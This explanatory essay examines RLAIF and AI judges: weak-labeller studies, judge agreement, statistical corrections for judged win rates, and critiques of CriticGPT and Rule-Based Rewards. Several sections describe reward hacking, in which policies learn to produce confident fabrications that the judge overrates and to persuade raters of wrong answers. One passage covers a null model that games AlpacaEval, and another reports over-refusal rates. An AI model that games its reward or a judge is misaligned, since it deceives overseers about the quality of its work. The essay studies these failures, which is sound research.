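Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a labeller far weaker than the models trained on its labels. The labeller, OPT-125M, has 125 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the largest model they trained. They split Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues into two parts, trained OPT-125M on the human labels in one part, and had it label the other. Then they trained larger models on OPT-125M's labels and compared them with models trained on the human labels for the same pairs of responses.

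OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels only 60.6% of the time, but models trained on its labels did as well as those trained on human labels, or slightly better. This held for OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, for Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with seven billion, and for a second task, summarization. Models trained on labels from GPT-4, which was given instructions but not trained on the task, did no better than those trained on OPT-125M's labels.

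One reason for caution is that no people judged the results. Tao and Li scored the models' responses with a large reward model, which they call the gold reward, and had GPT-4 compare responses to 100 prompts. The GPT-4 comparison was also small. Its preferences were close to 50–50, but the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

The experiment may also have been insensitive to the quality of the labels. Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B on three versions of the data:

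| Training data | Match with human labels | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| All of OPT-125M's labels | 60.6% | 2.61 |
| Only labels that match people's | 100% | 2.56 |
| Only labels that contradict people's | 0% | 1.79 |

Labels that disagreed with the human label every time still produced over two thirds of the gain, probably because the gain is measured from a model with no fine-tuning. Before the preference step, each model learned to imitate the responses that the labeller had chosen. Even a response that people rejected is usually a sensible reply from an assistant, so a model that imitates it is much better than one that only continues text. Most of the gain probably came from this imitation step, which leaves less room for good labels to make a difference.

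Tao and Li instead prefer the explanation that the human labels were themselves unreliable. When OPT-125M and a person chose different responses, the gold reward was higher for OPT-125M's choice 44.3% of the time. The two disagreed on 39.4% of pairs, so by the gold reward's standard, the human labels were correct only about 4.5 percentage points more often overall (39.4% of the difference between 55.7% and 44.3%). The low agreement rate of 60.6% may therefore reflect two noisy sets of labels of nearly equal quality. When asked about the same pair ten times, GPT-4 gave its majority verdict 84% of the time on pairs where OPT-125M and people agreed, but 66% where they didn't, which also suggests that the disputed pairs were close.

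Both explanations can be true. Under either, OPT-125M is not a substitute for human labels in general, because it learned its preferences from them. It acted much like an ordinary reward model, extending people's judgements to new pairs. The most practical result is that the method still worked when people had labelled only a sixteenth of the data.

### Mixing human and AI labels

Tao and Li combine the two kinds of labels by having people label a small part of the data and a model label the rest. Lee and colleagues tried the simplest alternative, training a summarization reward model on human and AI labels together. The resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, and won 48% of direct comparisons with that policy. Neither difference was significant. Lee and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, training on AI labels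 first and then on human labels for the improved model's responses, or collecting many more AI labels than human ones.

Pooling has a weakness when AI labels far outnumber human labels. If a developer adds 5,000 human labels to 95,000 AI labels, people supply only one label in twenty, and the reward model will mostly learn the judge's biases. The human labels are more useful for measuring those biases. If people and the judge label the same 5,000 pairs, the developer can estimate where the judge goes wrong, then correct the other AI labels or have people label the kinds of pairs on which the judge is least reliable.

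Liu, Shi and Sun cite 2026 work by Xia and colleagues that combines abundant, biased AI labels with a small amount of high-quality human data and proves conditions under which the combination recovers people's preferences. These guarantees concern the preferences that the method learns, but a trained policy can still go wrong for the reasons below. The best way to divide labelling between AI and people may also depend on the subject. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues' results fit that choice, since harmlessness was the only task on which AI labels clearly did better.

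### Does closer agreement produce a better model?

If an AI judge's agreement with people predicted the quality of the model trained on its labels, a developer could choose a judge without training any models. Lee and colleagues report two relevant results, both for summarization.

| | Lower agreement | Higher agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Small judge against large judge** | | |
| Label agreement with people | 62.7% | 78.0% |
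| Win rate over SFT | 68% | 71% |
| Win rate over SFT, corrected for length | 59% | 59% |
| **Short against detailed instructions** | | |
| Label agreement with people | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Win rate over SFT | 63% | 67% |
| Win rate over SFT, corrected for length | 59% | 63% |

One comparison suggests that a judge's agreement with human labels has little effect on the policy trained on its labels. When PaLM 2 XS replaced PaLM 2 L as the judge, agreement fell by 15 points but the policy's win rate fell by only three points (p = 0.07), and the difference in win rate disappeared after correcting for length. Another comparison suggests that agreement has a large effect. When only the instructions changed, agreement differed by two points, but people preferred the policy trained on the better labels in 59% of direct comparisons.

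The results conflict less than they seem to, because the 59% comes from a direct comparison, while the 68% and 71% are win rates over the SFT model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those two win rates imply that the large judge's policy would beat the small judge's in about 53.5% of direct comparisons. For the two sets of instructions, win rates of 63% and 67% imply about 54.4%. By this measure, closer agreement helped slightly in both cases, but a 15-point improvement in agreement helped no more than a two-point one.

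Position bias may explain why training on the small judge's labels did so little harm. PaLM 2 XS chose the same position in both orders on 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. Averaging the two orders pulled its labels on those pairs towards 0.5. The agreement calculation converts every label to a firm choice, so a label of 0.51 for the wrong summary counts as a full error, though it has almost no effect in training. If the small judge's averaged labels were right half the time on those pairs, they must have matched people's choices on about 79% of the others, roughly the large judge's overall rate. Its lower overall agreement would then come mostly from the pairs affected by position bias.

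A small rise in agreement can accompany a larger change in what the judge rewards. The detailed instructions asked for coverage, among other things, so if the final raters valued summaries that covered more of the post, the instructions could have helped in a way that agreement doesn't measure.

How a developer uses a judge can matter as much as the choice of judge. In another experiment, PaLM 2 XS scored summaries directly during training instead of labelling pairs for a reward model. The resulting policy beat the SFT model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the version trained with a reward model. It also beat that version in 60% of direct comparisons (56% after correcting for length). Its win rate against the SFT model was about as high as that of RLHF, even though the small judge agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring avoids the losses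 from training a reward model, including the reward model's tendency to go stale as the policy changes.

Agreement is therefore useful for rejecting a judge that does no better than chance, but these results don't justify using it to rank reasonably good judges. Two pairs of policies are too few to estimate how agreement relates to the quality of the trained policy. A convincing study would train policies on labels from perhaps ten judges with a wide range of agreement rates, repeat each training run several times, and have people compare the policies' outputs.

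### How training exploits systematic errors

The kind of error a judge makes helps explain why agreement is such a weak predictor. Random errors make preferences look weaker but don't change their order. In the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a two-point lead wins 88% of the time. If a judge flips 15% of its labels at random, the response wins about 77% of the time and its apparent lead shrinks to 1.2 points. With enough labels, the reward model still ranks the responses correctly, and a weaker penalty for drifting from the SFT model can make up for the smaller lead.

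Systematic errors are different because the policy can seek them out. Say that an SFT model writes ordinary answers 90% of the time, good ones 9% of the time, and confident fabrications 1% of the time. Their true quality is 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the ordinary and good answers correctly but gives the fabrications a 2. In a random pair of this model's answers, the reward model makes a mistake only when exactly one of the two is a fabrication, which happens about 2% of the time. Its accuracy would look excellent. The formula for the ideal policy gives the results of training with weaker and weaker penalties:

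| | Fabrications | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 1% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| β = 1 | 6% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| β = 0.5 | 26% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| β = 0.25 | 84% | 1.81 | −0.70 |

A little training improves the answers, because the gain from more good answers at first outweighs the harm from fabrications. With further training, the reward keeps rising but quality falls. A developer who watched only the reward would therefore choose the last row. Checking the reward model's accuracy on the SFT model's answers would not reveal this decline either.

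Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest predicted reward, which are disproportionately overrated. In the 2026 rubric experiments of Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was also not a reliable guide to usefulness in training, though probably because the reward produced ties rather than because the policy exploited errors in it.

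Human labels have the same weakness. The models that Wen and colleagues trained with RLHF became better at convincing people of wrong answers, because the people whose judgements shaped the reward had predictable blind spots. This complicates any comparison between RLHF and RLAIF. If the final raters work as quickly as the original labellers did, they will miss the same faults in the RLHF model that the labellers missed, but they may notice faults in the RLAIF model that the AI judge missed. The two models could then appear tied even if the one trained on AI labels were more accurate, and only a separate check of correctness would reveal the difference.

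A developer can reduce the damage by averaging several reward models, so that the policy gains less from errors peculiar to one model, or by subtracting a penalty from the reward where the reward model is uncertain. Liu, Shi and Sun list both defences. Neither works against an error that all the reward models make confidently, and such errors are likely if the models all learned from the same judge's labels.

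The more direct check is to measure agreement again after training. The developer has people label pairs of responses from the trained policy, then compares the judge's agreement with them on these pairs to its agreement on pairs from the SFT model. Some decline is normal if the two responses in each new pair are closer in quality. But if the judge now prefers responses that people confidently reject, and those responses share a feature that became more common during training, the policy has probably learned to exploit the judge.

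## Checking a reported percentage gain

A developer may report that AI feedback made a model "16% better", or that the new model "wins 60% of comparisons". Neither figure means much until a reader has answers to these questions, in this order:

1. What is it a percentage of?
2. Which baseline did the new model beat?
3. Who judged the responses?
4. Which prompts and responses did they judge?
5. How uncertain is the figure?
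6. From how many attempts did the developer choose it?

### One result, several headlines

In Lee and colleagues' comparison of RLAIF with RLHF, people rated 88% of the RLAIF model's replies as harmless, 76% of the RLHF model's and 64% of the SFT model's. A press release could truthfully use any of these headlines:

| Headline | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 12 points more harmless than RLHF | 88 − 76 |
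| 16% more harmless replies than RLHF | 12 / 76 |
| Half as many harmful replies as RLHF | 12% against 24% |
| 24 points more harmless than the SFT model | 88 − 64 |
| Two thirds fewer harmful replies than the SFT model | 12% against 36% |

The first three headlines describe the same gain over the same baseline. A relative gain depends on which outcome the developer counts, so a rise from 76% to 88% looks modest as a gain in harmless replies and dramatic as a cut in harmful ones. Neither version is dishonest, and a company that handles complaints about harmful replies would see them halve. But a reader can work out every headline in the table from the two rates, and can't recover those rates from "16%" or "half" alone.

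A 60% win rate can also be reported as 10 points above an even split, 20 points above the opponent's 40%, or 50% more wins than losses.

Changing the baseline from RLHF to SFT doubles the gain in points. The SFT model is the right baseline for showing that training had an effect, and the RLHF model for showing that AI labels can replace human ones. A baseline can also be too weak for either purpose, for example when the SFT model was trained on a weaker model's answers and the judge could have written better ones.

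### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

If an AI judge decided the winners, the reported win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picked the new model. To convert this into the share in which people would pick the new model, a reader needs the judge's sensitivity, which is how often it picks the new model when people do, and its specificity, which is how often it picks the old model when people do.

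Without ties, a judged win rate follows Collot and colleagues' formula for a judged violation rate:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true win rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

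Each judge in the next table agrees with people 85% of the time when the human labels split evenly between the two models.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True win rate when the judge reports 60% | Report for two equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 57% | 55% |
| 85% | 85% | 64% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 71% | 45% |

In the extreme cases, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 70% give a true win rate of 43%, and swapping the two gives 86%. A judge with an 85% agreement rate can therefore report a 60% win rate for a new model that people like less than the old one. The reported win rate only shows that people prefer the new model if it is above 65%.

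The judge with 90% sensitivity is probably the most realistic of the three when the new model was trained on the judge's own labels, because the model has learned to write what the judge favours. More comparisons don't correct for this preference. If two models are equal and this judge compares them on 1,000 prompts, the result will be a statistically significant win for the new model about 89% of the time. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) makes the general point that treating predicted labels as real observations inflates the rate of false positives.

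Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six older models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used a tenth of the human-labelled pairs to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and repeated the test with 100 random splits. The uncorrected win rate was biased for all six models. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

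The intervals are wide because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is called Youden's J. With a J of 0.7, a one-point error in the observed win rate becomes 1.4 points in the corrected rate, and with a J of 0.3 it becomes 3.3 points. The division magnifies errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity in the same way. In another test on real win rates, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports average interval widths of 0.76 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1.

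A developer who has human labels could also ignore the judge and compute the win rate from those labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the corrected figure is more precise than this human-only estimate. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85.4%, even with unlimited AI labels and evenly matched models. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier, GPT-4.1-mini already met it.

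### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference usually gives a more precise estimate from the same human labels. People label a small random sample of comparisons, and the judge labels both that sample and a much larger set without human labels. The developer measures the difference between the judge's average and people's average on the sample, then corrects the judge's average on the larger set by that difference.

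Count a verdict as 1 if it favours the new model and 0 if it favours the old one. The estimate is

λ × (judge's average on the large set) + average on the sample of (human verdict − λ × judge's verdict)

where λ sets how heavily to rely on the judge. Suppose the judge gives the new model 60% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 300 comparisons, people give it 56% and the judge gives it 59%. With λ at 1, the estimate is 60% plus the gap of −3 points, or 57%. With λ at 0 it is 56%, the result from human labels alone.

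Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) prove in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. The judge's bias affects its average on both sets equally, so it cancels. They also show that, with the best λ and a very large set of AI labels, the share of human labels a developer saves is roughly the squared correlation between the human and AI results. They derive this for differences in score between two translation systems, but it also holds for win-or-lose verdicts, where the correlation is the phi coefficient.

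The next table compares the methods for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. People would prefer the new model in 57% of all comparisons. The developer has 300 human labels and 10,000 further AI labels.

| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels, uncorrected | 60% | ±1.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 57% | ±5.6 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 57% | ±5.8 points |
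| Prediction-powered inference | 57% | ±4.0 points |

The uncorrected figure is the most precise, but it is the only one that is wrong. With prediction-powered inference, the 300 human labels give an estimate about as precise as 600 would give on their own, because the squared correlation between the AI and human labels is 0.5.

The saving is much smaller on harder comparisons. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of a public set of votes from LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. If the labels were split evenly between two options, with no ties, that rate would give a correlation of about 0.37 and a saving of only about 13%, so a developer would need 260 human labels to match the precision of 300. The paper's method aims to increase the saving by predicting which comparisons the judge will get right and using AI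 labels only for those.

The human-labelled comparisons must be a random sample of the comparisons the developer wants to draw conclusions about, not a set picked for being disputed or interesting. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work in this area also assumes that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer methods relax this. A developer should choose the sample before looking at any verdicts.

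### When the models or the prompts change

Human labels go out of date when a developer releases a new model, so measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them is appealing. In support of this, Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that if the judge's error rates stay the same, their correction remains unbiased even when the new model wins more often than the models in the labelled set. Prediction-powered inference doesn't stay unbiased in this case, because the gap between the judge's average and the human average changes with the true win rate.

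Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether error rates do stay the same. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and an AI judge marked the answers as correct or incorrect. Known answers took the place of human labels. These are the results for biology, with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's lead in accuracy | 95% interval |
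|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| AI labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge rated Gemma clearly worse than Qwen, although Gemma was better. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models more than doubled the error, from about 17 points to about 38. Youden's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by ten points.

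Fiedler chose biology as an example of failure. In mathematics, the two models were almost equal, with a true difference of 0.3 points. Prediction-powered inference came within about a point of that, but the correction with shared error rates still reported a significant 8.9-point lead for Qwen, even though the judge's J did not differ significantly between the two models. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models. Old error rates are especially unsafe for a model trained on the judge's labels, since it may have learned to exploit the judge.

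The null-model experiment is an extreme case of a judge's error rates not carrying over from one set of responses to another. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model", a program that gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. They designed the reply to exploit the judge, and it reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. People would have given it no wins. If we treat the 86.5% as a plain win rate and correct it for a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, it rises to 95%, further from the human result, because those error rates describe honest responses.

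The attack dates from 2024 and may not work on current judges. It still shows that a model can get a high win rate from a judge, even after a correction for length, without giving good responses. Collecting a few human labels on the null model's outputs, or reading ten of its replies, would have exposed it immediately.

### Uncertainty and the number of attempts

A margin of error is only useful if the developer says what it covers. It may cover the choice of prompts, the limited number of human labels, the judge's variation from run to run, or a combination of these. The margin of ±1.0 points for uncorrected AI labels covers only the choice of prompts, which is why it could exclude the true value. Hardly any margins cover variation between training runs, because measuring it requires training the model several times.

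The margin is also valid only if the developer ran a single test. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, all exactly as good as the baseline, and tests each against the baseline on a separate set of 300 prompts. On average, the best version will win about 54% of its comparisons, and there is a 22% chance that at least one version will show a statistically significant lead. Trying several judges, benchmarks, sets of instructions or measures has a similar effect.

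Developers can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of prompts and reporting its result on a new set. If all ten versions are equal to the baseline, the chosen one will then average 50%. A reader usually can't tell how many attempts came before a published result, so it is a good sign when a developer discloses the number.

### OpenAI's CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out errors in code. People preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the bugs had occurred naturally, and in over 80% of cases where contractors had inserted them.

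The 63% is a preference rate, with ties counted as half a win, so equally good critiques would score 50%. It doesn't mean that CriticGPT found 63% more bugs. The human critiques came from contractors in the pool OpenAI used for ChatGPT's training data. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique, which makes them a serious baseline, but McAleese and colleagues say better human reviewers surely exist.

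Contractors from the same pool rated the critiques without knowing who had written each one, and they never rated their own. However, CriticGPT had trained on ratings from such contractors, so the test partly measures how well it learned their preferences. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, so the evidence isn't only about preferences.

The choice of programs matters more. Every program in the two test sets contained a known bug, so the 63% doesn't show how well a developer would do with CriticGPT on correct code, where any serious bug it reports is a false alarm. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and their critiques included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own.

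Another pair of figures in the paper could be misread as a fourfold improvement. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer with the critique and found a substantial flaw in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it flagged half of all the answers, those found to be flawed would make up 12% of the total. The contractors who saw a critique may also have been too easily persuaded by it.

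OpenAI did not test whether a model trained with CriticGPT's help writes better code. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal evaluation but say it is too expensive. They assume that catching more bugs improves the trained model, but acknowledge that a critic's consistent biases could make it worse. OpenAI's researchers ran the tests and its contractors supplied the ratings, so the paper's figures are not an independent check.

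### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI's other 2024 claim concerns training a model to refuse unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". An AI judge estimated the probability that each statement was true of a response, and a weighted sum of these probabilities became part of the reward. The researchers needed only 518 human-labelled responses, which they used to tune the judge's instructions.

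The abstract reports an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels. F1 here is the harmonic mean of two percentages, 2ab / (a + b), where a is the share of responses without unsafe content and b is the share of safe prompts that the model didn't refuse. The human evaluation gave these results:

| Training | No unsafe content | Safe prompts not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
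| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with human safety labels scored higher on safety alone. The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards had a higher F1 because it refused 3% of safe prompts instead of 15%, a large and useful improvement. But the model with no safety data also had a higher F1 than the human-label model, whose score of 91.7 is therefore a weak baseline on this measure. The Rule-Based Rewards model beat the model with no safety data by only 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 points if the two scores are independent.

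That odd ranking probably comes from the mix of prompts. Only 70 of the 353 prompts in the human evaluation called for a flat refusal, and the safety percentage seems to cover responses to nearly all the prompts. A model can therefore score over 90% for safety while often complying with unsafe requests. Mu and colleagues also tested the models on 790 prompts from real conversations that an automated filter had marked as unsafe. The model with no safety data avoided unsafe content in 69.3% of its responses to these prompts, compared with 99.8% for the model with human labels and 96.0% for the model with Rule-Based Rewards.

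On a public set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, the three models complied with 99.5%, 95.5% and 99.5%, in the same order. Combining these two tests gives F1 scores of 81.7, 97.6 and 97.7. The advantage of Rule-Based Rewards over human labels shrinks from 5.4 points to 0.1, which suggests that the advantage depends heavily on how many borderline prompts the test contains. But an AI judge using the training rules scored these public tests, and its errors may favour the model trained on those rules.

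The human baseline also depended on one batch of labels. After the first training run, the model refused every safe prompt in the test because the annotators had supplied too few examples of bad refusals. The researchers repaired the data and trained again. A better batch might have narrowed the gap further, but the difficulty of collecting good labels is one argument for writing rules instead.

The human raters were members of the research team. They saw the responses in random order and without the models' names, but people who helped develop a policy are not typical judges of it. For the automated scores, the researchers averaged five versions from late in each training run instead of picking the best, which is good practice. They also published code and synthetic data, so outsiders can inspect the rules and test them on other models, but all the reported scores come from OpenAI.

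### The developer's case: cost and speed

A developer could fairly reply that nobody can run a human study for every change to a model. AI labels are much cheaper than human ones, but their speed may matter more. Zheng, Pang and colleagues note that a new model usually needs weeks or months to collect enough human votes on Chatbot Arena. A team that tests several versions a day can't wait that long, and without an AI judge it would often have no measurement.

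The reply is strongest for expert work. A careful code review took OpenAI's contractors 50 minutes, and at that rate 300 reviews would take 250 hours. The reply is weaker for ordinary preferences. At Lee and colleagues' estimate of $0.67 per human label, three labels on each of 300 pairs would cost about $600, far less than training a model.

The evidence a developer needs also depends on the decision. An uncorrected judge is good enough for discarding a version that loses 80% of its comparisons, and choosing the wrong one of two similar versions usually does little harm. A published claim that one model is better than another needs stronger evidence. By then the developer has only one or two versions left to test, so they can afford to collect a few hundred human labels and combine them with all the AI labels they already have for those versions.
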